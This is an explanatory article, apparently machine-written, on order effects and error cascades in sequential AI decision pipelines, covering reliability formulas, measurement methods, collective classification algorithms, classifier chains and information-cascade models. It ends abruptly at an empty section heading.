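# Order effects and error cascades in sequential AI decision pipelines

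## What order effects and error cascades are, and how they are measured

In a sequential pipeline, some decisions take the outputs of earlier decisions as input. Many AI systems work this way. A program labels a web page partly by the labels it has already given to linked pages. A recommender ranks films using clicks that its own earlier rankings helped to produce. A language-model agent, which works through a task in steps and often calls software tools, produces each step from a record of the earlier ones. Such pipelines can have two problems that a single isolated decision cannot. The final result can depend on the order of processing, and an early mistake can spread to later decisions.

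In an invented example, three AI models process a car insurance claim in sequence. The first extracts the date, the type of damage and the repair estimate from the claimant's documents, which the other two cannot access. The second sorts the claim into "minor" or "major", and the third approves it, rejects it or refers it to a person. If the first model misreads an estimate of $10.5K as $105K, the second labels the claim "major" and the third rejects it because the estimate exceeds the car's value. Both later models handle their input correctly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the same misreading at an imagined manufacturer, where a forecast of 105K units instead of 10.5K leads other agents to order materials, rearrange the factory and reserve trucks for ten times the real demand.

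An error cascade is the spread of one early error into later decisions that would otherwise have been right. An order effect is a change in the final result that comes only from changing the order of items, deciders or information.

### Three meanings of "order"

The order of items is the sequence in which a system handles separate cases, such as a day's claims. It matters when handling one case affects how the system handles the next. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked language models to grade 25 unrelated items in one prompt, a common way to save money. One model marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two random batches and correct again in another. Across the harder tasks, the order of the neighbouring items accounted for 42 to 69% of the underlying difference between two random batchings. The rest came mostly from the item's own position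 and from which other items were in the batch.

The order of deciders is the sequence in which models or people handle a case. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, passed 127 multiple-choice programming questions through GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each of which received the question and the current answer. The pipeline got 99.2% right with Gemini last, but 71.7% when the order was reversed and GPT-4o came last. Those figures are close to what Gemini and GPT-4o, respectively, scored alone. On a set of standardised exam questions, however, the reversed order did better, by 87.1% to 81.4%, so putting the strongest model last may not be a reliable rule.

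The order of information is the arrangement of material within one input, such as whether the police report comes before or after the claimant's statement. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models by shuffling answer options, text passages, documents and images. Even the most stable model changed its answer on 13.4% of questions when it received the same material in six different orders.

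An order effect can occur without an error cascade. For example, two borderline claims may compete for an investigator's last free hour, and the first one gets it without anyone making a mistake. An error cascade can also occur without an order effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. If a model misreads one number, every later total is wrong, but shuffling the numbers doesn't change the error in the final total because addition gives the same sum in any order.

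An information cascade, which is distinct from an error cascade, is a state in which deciders rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. The answer they settle on can be right or wrong.

### The serial reliability formula

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the task succeeds only when every step does, then the chance of success is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

A ten-step task with a 95% success rate per step succeeds 59.9% of the time. Sinha and colleagues also solve the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*: *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the success rate per step. Success drops below one half at step 14 when *p* is 95% and at step 69 when *p* is 99%. Small gains in the reliability of each step therefore greatly increase the length of task a system can finish.

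The formula assumes that errors are never corrected and that they are independent, meaning a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at any other step.

When errors are not independent, the probability of success is still exactly a product of conditional probabilities, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where each factor is the chance of getting that step right given that all the earlier ones were right (*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, 2025). How far this product departs from *p*ⁿ depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. For ten steps that are each 95% accurate on average, success is 95% if all ten fail in the same 5% of runs. If no run contains more than one error, each step fails in a different 5% of runs, and success is 50%. The 59.9% expected under independence lies between these limits.

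*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) states that clustered errors can push success below *p*ⁿ. That cannot happen if *p* is the average accuracy of a step, but the mistake is easy to make because a cascade lowers that average. If a step is right 95% of the time when every earlier step was right, but only 60% of the time after an error, the chance of a flawless ten-step run is still 59.9%, because the 60% rate never applies in a flawless run. The other runs lower the average accuracy of a step to 88%, and using that average as *p* gives a success rate of 28%, less than half the true figure.

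Fixing half of all errors before the next step uses them raises each step's effective reliability from 95% to 97.5%, so ten steps succeed 77.6% of the time. Any new errors the fixes introduce lower that figure.

It is hard to tell from success rates whether real agents meet these assumptions. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. A constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls instead as an agent proceeds.

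Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step on half its tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 62.7% of ten-step tasks and 47.0% of twenty-step tasks. Squaring the ten-step figure predicts only 39.3%, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes, although its failure rate is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Under assumptions that Zhao lists but cannot test, they count against a falling failure rate for five frontier models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the answer depends on the source of the human working times.

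A good fit does not show that the assumptions hold either. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, most of them now well behind the best, and found that the *p*ⁿ shape fit 28 of 36 model-task combinations better than two alternatives did. Yet within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising failure rate. That may be right, but the average includes steps after a first error, so a cascade would produce the same decline even if the chance of a first error were constant.

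### Reordering and counting the changes

The most direct test for an order effect is to shuffle the order, run the system again and count the results that change. The share that changes is called the flip rate. Measuring it takes little work because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Its main weakness is that language models can answer differently even when nothing has changed. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also ran one fixed order six times. On questions about sets of medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 10% of questions across six different orders and on 3% across six runs of the same order. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 14% and 10%, so most of the apparent order effect could have been chance. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that, for two of three commercial models, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed answers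 about as often as asking the same question again.

Flip rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Paruchuri and colleagues count a question as flipped if any of its six answers differs from the others, while Xie and Alanwar compare two batchings at a time. If a yes-or-no decision comes out "yes" in 90% of orders, two random orders disagree 18% of the time, but six random orders contain at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

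A flip rate also doesn't measure position bias, which is a preference for an option because of its place in a list or prompt. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), one way of prompting a Llama model made its accuracy far more even across answer positions, but the flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. The model favoured particular positions much less, but its answers still depended on the arrangement.

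A flip does not show which of the two results is right. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, new random batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions on the harder tasks, compared with 4 to 8% for trivial changes such as renaming the items. Agreement with human labels barely moved because batching corrected some decisions and made others wrong, so an accuracy test alone would have missed nearly all of these changes.

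### Comparing with an independent baseline

An independent baseline is the result when the same deciders judge the same items without seeing each other's outputs. For the insurance claim, the deciding model would work from the documents, not from the category another model had assigned. The difference between the pipeline's results and the baseline measures the effect of seeing earlier outputs.

Comparing batch grading with single-item grading can reveal a consistent shift that shuffling would miss. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, verdicts from one random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 11 to 20% of decisions. If batching only added random variation, a majority vote over many batches should have matched the single-item verdicts, but the majority of fifteen batches still differed on 8 to 18%. One model flagged 49% of social-media comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time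 and 31% when it graded them in batches.

The baseline is only a point of comparison, because deciders who see more may do better. For some larger models, batching improved the ranking of harmful comments. "Independent" refers only to what the deciders see. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so five of them can agree on a wrong answer without any contact.

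### Injecting an error and replaying the later steps

An experimenter can study a cascade directly by putting a known error into an early output and letting the later steps run. Singh and Pawar did this in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), using a chain of four agents that extract figures from company filings, compute ratios, write a report and review it. They altered 346 figures right after the extraction, for example by raising or lowering dollar amounts by 15 to 40%. With no checks between the agents, 60.7% of the errors were still in the final report.

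The point at which an error enters the pipeline affects how the agent can respond to it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes altering an agent's first tool call after the agent has written it but before the tool runs, so that a request about London becomes one about Manchester. The agent can't refuse the wrong city and can only notice the error when the tool's reply is about the wrong place.

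The same method can trace a failure back to the step that caused it. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the experimenter resets the environment to its state just before a suspect step, executes a different action, lets the agent regenerate everything that follows, and repeats this several times. Reading the record of the run is a poor substitute. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best accuracy at identifying the responsible step this way was about 14% on one benchmark of failed runs.

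A rerun may succeed by luck, however. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that *ReplayRCA* pairs each changed action with a replay of the original as a placebo. Only the difference between the two results is evidence about the step, and only if the reset restored everything relevant, including anything unlogged, such as the contents of an outside database.

Experimenters can inject errors to see what happens to them, but not to learn how often such errors arise in ordinary use. The survival rate also depends on which errors they choose. For example, the models that Singh and Pawar tried as detectors caught 71 to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which more often looked plausible.

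### Counting repairs and harms

The remaining measurement covers one stage at a time. The repair rate is how often a later stage corrects a wrong input, and the harm rate is how often it makes a correct one wrong. Both require known correct answers, which a live system usually lacks.

Repair and harm rates cannot be compared directly when one is a share of wrong inputs and the other a share of right ones. Suppose 1,000 claims reach a reviewing model and 50 contain an error. A reviewer that repairs 40% of the wrong claims and spoils 4% of the right ones fixes 20 and damages 38. The pipeline ends up worse off, although the repair rate is ten times the harm rate. Barrak reports that a Claude model in the middle position repaired 10.0% and harmed 0.25%, but does not clearly state the denominators. The figures are consistent with shares of all cases. If that is what they are, the model repaired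 more than 10% of its wrong inputs.

Counting revised answers can badly overstate how often checking succeeds, because a revised answer may still be wrong. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, examined models that revised their answers after debating other models or being asked to check their own work. Depending on the model and the test, 53 to 94% of the revised answers were wrong, mostly because one wrong answer had replaced another. Nilayam and colleagues count every changed answer as a revision, so their figures mix deliberate corrections with random variation. Separating the two requires running the stage again on an identical input, the same control that a flip rate needs.

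## Classifying linked items one after another

Research papers cite other papers, web pages link to other pages, and bank accounts send money to other accounts. A program that labels such items can use these links as evidence. A paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks. This tendency of similar items to link to each other is called homophily. Links between items with different labels can also help. If professors' home pages link mainly to students' pages, a link from a known professor's page suggests that the linked page belongs to a student.

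Collective classification means labelling linked items jointly, using the labels of neighbours as evidence. The program usually has to predict the neighbours' labels too, so the sequential pipeline forms a loop. A paper's label is an input to the labels of the papers it cites, and their labels are inputs to its own.

Labelling linked items jointly can be much more accurate than labelling each one separately. In *Collective Classification in Network Data*, Sen, Namata and colleagues (2008) sorted 2,708 machine-learning papers in the Cora collection into seven topics. A classifier that labelled each paper separately, using only its words, got 73.6% right. Adding the labels of citing and cited papers raised that to 84.6%. On another collection, CiteSeer, accuracy rose only from 73.3% to 76.3%. In artificial networks with little homophily, joint labelling did no better than labelling each item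 separately.

Getoor's *Link-based Classification* reviews early experiments in which adding the words of neighbouring pages reduced accuracy, while adding their categories improved it. A label condenses a whole page into one value that a classifier can easily learn to use. But unlike the page's words, which are known, the label is a guess, and if it is wrong, it can lead the classifier to mislabel any item linked to the page.

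In principle, a program could score every combination of labels and choose the best. But 100 papers and seven topics give more than 10⁸⁴ combinations, and no known method finds the best one efficiently for all networks. Practical systems therefore use approximations whose results depend on the order in which items are processed.

### The iterative classification algorithm

The simplest widely used method is the iterative classification algorithm. In the version that Sen and colleagues describe, it has four steps.

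1. A classifier gives every unlabelled item a first label from the item's own attributes, such as the words on a page.
2. The program puts the unlabelled items in a visiting order.
3. It visits each item in turn, summarises the current labels of the neighbours, and predicts the item's label again from its attributes and that summary. The new label replaces the old one at once, so the next item in the order may already depend on it.
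4. It repeats the passes until no label changes or until it reaches a fixed number of passes.

The summary in step 3 is necessary because items have different numbers of neighbours, while most classifiers need an input of fixed length. A common summary counts the neighbours with each label. For example, a page linked to one student page and two course pages gets the counts (1, 2), regardless of the order in which the program lists its neighbours.

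Some versions vary these steps. The version in *Dynamic Stacked Generalization for Node Classification on Networks* (Han and Wilson, 2016) starts with no predicted labels, ignores neighbours that have no label yet, and draws a new random order for each pass. The version in *Cautious Collective Classification* (McDowell, Gupta and Aha, 2009) updates all items simultaneously from the labels of the previous pass, so no item comes first. These programming details can determine the result.

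### An example with two items

Suppose two linked items can each be positive (+1) or negative (−1). The first has an own score of +0.4, meaning that its attributes weakly favour the positive label. The second has an own score of −0.6. Each item takes the sign of its own score plus its neighbour's label:

*y*₁ = sign(0.4 + *y*₂)

*y*₂ = sign(−0.6 + *y*₁)

A neighbour without a label adds nothing. If the program starts with no labels and visits the first item first, that item becomes positive because 0.4 is above zero. The second item then has a total of −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 and becomes positive too. If the program visits the second item first, that item becomes negative, and the first then becomes negative too because 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Further passes change neither result.

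Now suppose the program first labels each item from its own score, which gives (+, −). If it then visits the first item first, that item becomes negative because its neighbour already has a negative label, and the final result is (−, −). If it visits the second item first, the final result is (+, +), so each order now gives the result that the other gave before.

If the program updates both items at the same time from (+, −), each gets the other's label, giving (−, +). The next update restores (+, −), and the labels alternate forever.

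A joint score shows which result fits the evidence better. It adds each item's own score times its label, plus the product of the two labels, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't:

*S* = 0.4*y*₁ − 0.6*y*₂ + *y*₁*y*₂

| Starting labels | Item visited first | Result | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | (+, +) | 0.8 |
| None | Second | (−, −) | 1.2 |
| From own scores | First | (−, −) | 1.2 |
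| From own scores | Second | (+, +) | 0.8 |
| From own scores | Both at once | Alternates between (+, −) and (−, +) | 0 and −2 |

Visiting the most confident item first works well only in some versions of the algorithm. When the items start without labels, this rule finds the better answer, because the second item has stronger evidence than the first (0.6 against 0.4) and is labeled before the weaker evidence can override it. When the items start with labels, the same rule finds the worse answer, because the second item immediately switches to match the first item's weakly supported label.

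When items are visited one at a time, the labels eventually stop changing. Each visit picks the label that makes the joint score *S* as high as possible given the other label, so *S* never falls, and there are only four combinations of labels. Simultaneous updating can lower *S*. From (+, −), changing only the first label would raise *S* by 1.2 and changing only the second would raise it by 0.8, but changing both lowers it by 2.

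This argument requires the influence between linked items to be symmetric, but a classifier learned from data may not meet this requirement. If one item always copies its neighbour's label and the neighbour always takes the opposite of that item's label, the labels never settle, whatever order the items are visited in. This is why the number of passes is limited.

A higher joint score does not guarantee correct labels. If both items are really positive, a classifier that visits the second item first, with no starting labels, wrongly labels it negative. That error then leads the classifier to label the first item negative too, although the first item's own evidence would have given the correct label. This error cascade produces two mistakes, while the independent baseline, (+, −), has only one.

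The order matters in this example because the two items' own scores disagree and the link outweighs each of them. If the second item's own score were −1.5, its neighbour could never change its label, and every order would end at (−, −). If the link had a weight of 0.3 instead of 1, both items would keep the labels that their own scores favour.

### Gibbs sampling and loopy belief propagation

The iterative algorithm treats a label that barely won as if it were certain. Two other common methods keep track of the uncertainty.

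Gibbs sampling also visits items one after another, but it draws each label at random according to its probability. In the two-item example, let the probability of each combination be proportional to *e* raised to its joint score. The first item then becomes positive with probability 94% when the second is currently positive, and 23% when the second is negative. The program discards the early passes, which still reflect the starting point, and then counts how often each item has each label. In the long run, the first item is negative 52% of the time and the second 65%, regardless of the starting labels or the visiting order. Choosing the more frequent label for each item gives (−, −), with the 52% indicating a close decision on the first item.

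That independence from order holds when all the probabilities come from one consistent joint model. In collective classification they usually come from a learned classifier, and Sen and colleagues point out that they are not guaranteed to be the right ones to sample from. Gibbs sampling is also slow. In their tests on CiteSeer with naive Bayes, a simple classifier, it took more than three hours, while iterative classification took 14 minutes. The two methods had very similar accuracy in almost all experiments.

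Loopy belief propagation has no random draws. The program computes a message from each item *i* to each neighbour *j*, which states how strongly *i*'s evidence supports each possible label of *j*:

*m*ᵢ→ⱼ(*y*ⱼ) ∝ Σ φᵢ(*y*ᵢ) ψ(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ∏ *m*ₖ→ᵢ(*y*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible labels of *i*. φᵢ is the weight of *i*'s own evidence for a label, ψ measures how well two labels fit together across a link, and the product covers the messages to *i* from all its neighbours *k* except *j*. Leaving out *j* prevents *j*'s own evidence from being sent back to it as if it were independent support. The program recalculates the messages until they stop changing, then combines each item's incoming messages with its own evidence.

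For the two items this gives exactly the same probabilities, 52% and 65%. Networks with loops are harder because the calculation can count the same evidence more than once. If three papers all cite one another, evidence from the first can pass through the second and third and return to the first, where it is counted again. In Sen and colleagues' artificial networks, belief propagation became less accurate than the attribute-only baseline when links became very dense.

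### What experiments found about visiting order

Experiments have mostly found that visiting order has little effect on overall accuracy, although the two-item example suggests it should matter a great deal. Getoor compared random orders, orders by confidence and orders by link diversity, which is the number of different labels among an item's neighbours. Ordering by diversity started with items whose neighbours agreed, since their labels should be more likely to be right. Final error rates had a standard deviation of about 0.001 across orders, or one item in a thousand.

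The order did affect how quickly accuracy improved. The algorithm reached its final accuracy sooner when it started with the least diverse neighbourhoods than when it started with the most diverse, and a random order brought the fastest improvement at the beginning. Sen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, also describe the algorithm as fairly robust to simple ordering strategies, including random order. In *Learning in Unlabeled Networks*, Kajdanowicz, Michalski and colleagues (2015) agree that random order can be quite robust, but note that the order changes the inputs to each prediction.

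Getoor found no accuracy advantage when she directly tested ordering items by confidence. She mentions that Neville and Jensen, who proposed processing predictions by confidence in 2000, reported better accuracy, but McDowell and colleagues explain that this study compared the method only with classifiers that ignored links. Their method also held back less confident labels at first, which is different from changing the order in which items are visited. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the order itself.

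The effect is so small probably in part because real items come with more information than the two in the example. In Getoor's usual set-up, many test papers were linked to papers whose true labels were given to the program, and those labels never changed during the passes. The papers' own words also provided reasonable starting labels. When Getoor removed the words and used only links, performance collapsed on two of her four data sets. She suggests that a good starting point matters most when there are few links. Starting labels may well matter more than visiting order.

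Items with few neighbours are the most vulnerable to labelling errors, because a single wrong label can decide how they are classified. Han and Wilson hid 80% of the labels in a network of 19,355 papers and predicted them from links alone. Average accuracy was about 45% for papers with one neighbour and over 60% for those with ten. Papers with many links may also be easier to classify for other reasons, so the outvoting of wrong labels may not explain the whole difference.

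The error rate can also stay stable while many labels change, as it did in Xie and Alanwar's batches, and Getoor measured total error, not the flip rate. Her results are good evidence that nobody needs to search for the perfect order to get good average accuracy, but they don't show that the label of a particular paper or bank account is independent of the order.

### Using only confident labels

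A program can also control which labels count as evidence, regardless of the order in which it visits items. McDowell and colleagues call this cautious inference. Their simplest version changes one step of iterative classification. In the first pass after assigning starting labels, the program uses only labels known to be true. In the next pass it adds the most confident 10% of its predictions, then the top 20%, and so on until it uses them all. It treats the predictions it isn't yet using as missing. A label used in one pass can still change in the next.

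Caution stops the oscillation in the two-item example. The program still updates both items simultaneously, but at first it uses only the more confident label, which is the second item's negative one. The first item becomes negative, and the second stays negative because its neighbour's label doesn't count yet. When both labels count in the next pass, nothing changes, and the program has reached the higher-scoring answer without having to visit the items in a particular order.

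McDowell and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks of 250 items with five possible labels. When none of the test labels were known, the cautious version was right 78.9% of the time and the ordinary one 72.3%. Gibbs sampling, which they also regard as cautious because uncertain labels fluctuate and so have less influence, reached 81.8%. When they changed Gibbs sampling to always pick the most likely label instead of drawing one at random, accuracy fell to 71.8%, about the level of ordinary iterative classification. Since nothing else in the method changed, this is strong evidence that the gain came from how it handled uncertainty.

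Caution helped most where a cascade was most likely. With 10% of labels known, cautious methods led by 6 to 7 percentage points under the standard settings, and by about 20 when the items' own attributes were weak. Stronger homophily also increased the gain, because a wrong label does more damage when the classifier relies heavily on neighbours. When half the labels were known, the methods performed much more similarly. According to McDowell and colleagues, the tests by Sen and colleagues were of this kind, which helps explain why those tests showed so little difference between Gibbs sampling and the simpler algorithm.

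Results on real networks were similar but less regular. On Cora, caution raised accuracy by 10.9 points for papers with three to five links but lowered it by 4.8 points for those with 11 to 20. On CiteSeer, it raised accuracy by 20.5 points and lowered it by 8.3 for the same groups. When a paper has many neighbours, their correct labels can usually outweigh a wrong one, so withholding labels may discard more good evidence than bad. The losses probably come from few papers, though, because papers had about three links on average.

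Caution can also apply to the links themselves. In *Node Classification in Uncertain Graphs*, Dallachiesa, Aggarwal and Palpanas (2014) consider networks in which some links may not be real, such as suspected interactions between proteins. One of their methods uses the most probable links first and adds less probable ones later. It also labels the most certain items first, but unlike the method of McDowell and colleagues, it never changes those labels. This prevents oscillation, but it also means that later evidence can't correct an early mistake.

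Kajdanowicz and colleagues describe another option, a method called Reflect and Correct, which is based on the observation that misclassified items tend to cluster together. It looks for likely clusters of errors and obtains the true label of a representative item in each. One correction can then spread through the links as the original mistake did.

### Training on true labels and running on predicted ones

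Cautious inference reduces the damage while the program runs, but part of the problem arises in training. A classifier normally learns from a network in which every label is known, so it learns how informative a neighbour's true label is. When it runs, many of its neighbours' labels are predictions, and some are wrong.

Suppose web pages are equally often student pages and course pages, and linked pages have the same true label 90% of the time. A classifier trained on true labels learns that a neighbour's label gives odds of 9 to 1 that the page has the same label. In use, it relies on predicted labels, which are right only 70% of the time. If those mistakes are random, a neighbour's predicted label matches the page's true label 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so the odds should be about 2 to 1. If a page's own words favour "student" by 4 to 1 and its only neighbour has the predicted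 label "course", the classifier switches the page to "course" because 9 to 1 outweighs 4 to 1, whereas the correct odds would have kept it as "student".

The mismatch makes cascades more likely by giving neighbours too much influence. The same problem can affect any model that learns from correct histories and then runs on its own outputs, and the errors can grow in long sequences.

McDowell and colleagues correct the weight by testing different limits on the influence of neighbours. They set aside part of the labelled network, hide its labels to imitate real use, and run the whole classification process with each limit. They then use the most accurate limit in the final system. On artificial networks with no known test labels, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points across 14 combinations of methods, and by 8.6 points when the items' own attributes were weak. The gains on real networks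 were smaller, and only about half were statistically significant. McDowell and colleagues suggest that the set-aside part of a real network may differ too much from the part on which the system will run.

Recurrent collective classification goes further by making training follow the same steps as prediction. Fan and Huang (2017), in *Recurrent Collective Classification*, write one pass of the iterative algorithm as

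*P*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *f*(*X*, *g*(*P*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾))

where *P*⁽ᵗ⁾ contains the predictions after pass *t*, *X* the items' own attributes, *g* the summary of the neighbours' predictions, and *f* the classifier. Ordinary training puts the true labels inside *g*. That would be appropriate only if the system's predictions were already perfect, in which case it wouldn't need repeated passes. Fan and Huang instead begin without the true labels and run all the passes. They compare the final predictions with the truth and trace the error back through every pass to adjust the classifier. The true labels measure the error but never serve as input. The classifier can therefore learn how far to trust neighbours that are sometimes wrong.

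The technique for tracing the error back is also used for recurrent neural networks, which likewise feed their outputs into later steps. It requires the classifier and the summary to be differentiable, so it doesn't work with every kind of classifier. All items update simultaneously in each pass, so visiting order doesn't matter.

To test the method, Fan and Huang deleted growing shares of the items' attributes, which made the first predictions worse. With 90% of the attributes gone, the recurrent method, which is trained the way it will run, was still around 90% accurate on the training networks of Cora and CiteSeer, compared with about 50% for iterative classification, Gibbs sampling and the attribute-only classifier. Much of this advantage did not carry over to new networks, where it was statistically significant at every level of deletion on Cora but only at 70% and 90% on CiteSeer.

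In the same experiments, the mismatch sometimes made iterative classification with ordinary training do worse than the attribute-only classifier, which ignores neighbours. This happened even on the networks used for training.

### Classifier chains

Order effects can also arise within a single item when it has several labels. A film, for example, can be a comedy, a romance, both or neither. A classifier chain predicts such labels one after another, and each prediction becomes an input to the next. It uses the fact that a joint probability is a product of conditional ones:

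P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

where *x* stands for the item's attributes. The equation holds for any order of the labels. With exact probabilities and a search through all combinations, the order would make no difference. But *n* yes-or-no labels have 2ⁿ combinations, so a chain usually just picks the likelier value at each step.

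That shortcut alone can create an order effect, even when every probability is exact. Suppose a film has a 30% chance of being both a comedy and a romance, 25% of being only a comedy, 5% of being only a romance and 40% of being neither. If the chain starts with comedy, it predicts "yes", because the total chance of comedy is 55%. Given that the film is a comedy, romance is also slightly more likely than not, so the result is "both". If the chain starts with romance, it predicts "no", because the total chance of romance is only 35%. Given that the film is not a romance, the chance of comedy is 38%, so the result is "neither", which is the most likely combination.

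The usual remedy is an ensemble of classifier chains, which trains many chains with different random orders and averages their predictions for each label. With the two orders above, the average is 47% for comedy and 45% for romance, so the ensemble assigns neither label. Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary order, but it doesn't always find the best combination of labels, and training and running many chains takes more computation.

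Each chain can still have the same training mismatch as a relational classifier. If it is trained with the true earlier labels as inputs, it will rely too heavily on those inputs when they are its own predictions. Different orders expose different labels to the resulting mistakes, so averaging across chains can reduce their effect. Training the later steps on predicted labels addresses the mismatch directly, if those predictions are for examples that the earlier steps weren't trained on.

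## When each decider sees what earlier deciders chose

Early mistakes can mislead even deciders who give each piece of evidence exactly the right weight. Better training therefore can't prevent every error cascade, though it can stop a classifier from trusting its neighbours' labels too much. Two economics papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), explain why. In both, people decide one after another. Each has a private signal, which is evidence that the others cannot see, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

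In Banerjee's opening example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers that tip from the first person's choice. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% chance and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up at A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

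Everyone in this line reasons soundly. The second person makes the best choice for herself, but her choice hides her evidence from everyone behind her. If she had followed her own tip, the third person would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and everyone from then on would have chosen B. Banerjee calls this harm to later deciders the herd externality.

His formal model has a whole range of options, only one of which pays. Each person has a signal with probability α, and a signal points to the right option with probability β. However many people there are, the chance that nobody finds the right option is

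(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If both probabilities are one half, there is a one-in-three chance that no one finds the right option. If the same people chose without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter of them would find it.

### How a choice stops carrying information

Bikhchandani and colleagues begin with a simpler case. An item is equally likely to be good or bad, and each decider adopts or rejects it. Each private signal is right with probability *p*, and one person's error does not make another's more likely. The public belief, *b*, is the probability that the item is good given only the choices so far. When a choice reveals a good signal, Bayes' rule raises the public belief to

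*b*′ = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

A good signal multiplies the odds that the item is good by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a bad signal divides them by the same factor, so one good and one bad signal cancel out.

The table shows a line in which the first two people adopt, signals are right 70% of the time, and a person facing even odds follows her own signal.

| Choices so far | Public belief that the item is good | Next person's belief if her signal is bad | What she does |
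|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | Follows her signal |
| One adoption | 70% | 50% | Follows her signal |
| Two adoptions | 84.5% | 70% | Adopts whatever her signal |

The third person would have adopted with either signal, so her choice carries no information. The public belief stays at 84.5%, and everyone after her faces the same situation. This is an information cascade. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) states that in this model, a decider whose signal has accuracy *q* follows it as long as the public belief is between 1 − *q* and *q*. Outside that range, she ignores her signal, so others learn nothing from her choice.

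Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that deciders need to see only the difference between the number of adoptions and rejections, not the whole list of earlier choices. A popularity count, like the download counts that listeners saw in the Music Lab experiment, can therefore stand in for the full list.

They also prove that a cascade almost certainly begins eventually when signals can take only a limited number of values and none of them is conclusive. If choices kept revealing signals, the public record would at some point outweigh any one person's evidence, and that person would then ignore her own signal. In practice a cascade usually starts long before the record is that strong.

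### The chance that everyone is wrong

When ties go to a person's own signal, the chance of a wrong cascade has a short derivation. Take the deciders two at a time. Both have the right signal with probability *p*², and a correct cascade begins. Both have the wrong signal with probability (1 − *p*)², and a wrong one begins. Otherwise their choices differ, the evidence cancels, and the next two people start from the same position as the first two. The first pair to agree therefore settles the matter for everyone:

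P(wrong cascade) = (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

At *p* = 0.7, the chance that a cascade is wrong is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%, which equals 100% minus the public belief of 84.5%. A cascade starts after about three and a half people on average, and only 1.3% of lines still have no cascade after ten people.

Making the line longer doesn't lower the 15.5% error rate. In the independent baseline, a majority vote of 11 people is wrong 7.8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. The same number of people in a line have just as much evidence between them, but their choices reveal almost none of it.

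Each person still benefits from seeing earlier choices. Someone who relies only on her own signal errs 30% of the time, about twice as often as someone late in the line. Telling people to ignore earlier choices would therefore make most of them worse off, at least if nobody later used the evidence their choices revealed.

The exact figure depends heavily on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people flip a coin when this happens. A second adoption is then weaker evidence, because it may come from someone with a bad signal whose coin landed on "adopt". The chance of a wrong cascade becomes (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)), which is 24.7% at *p* = 0.7.

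A tiny change in the signals can have the same effect. In *Observational Learning with a Budget*, Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) let signals differ in accuracy between good and bad items. A cascade is correct 84% of the time when both accuracies are 70%, but only about 75% of the time when one is slightly higher. If signals about bad items become more accurate, fewer bad items produce good signals, so a good signal is slightly stronger evidence than a bad one. After a single adoption, the next person no longer faces an exact tie and adopts even if her signal is bad, so one signal is enough to start a cascade. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone with a small budget for improving signals may do better by keeping the two accuracies equal than by spending all of it.

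### The order of deciders

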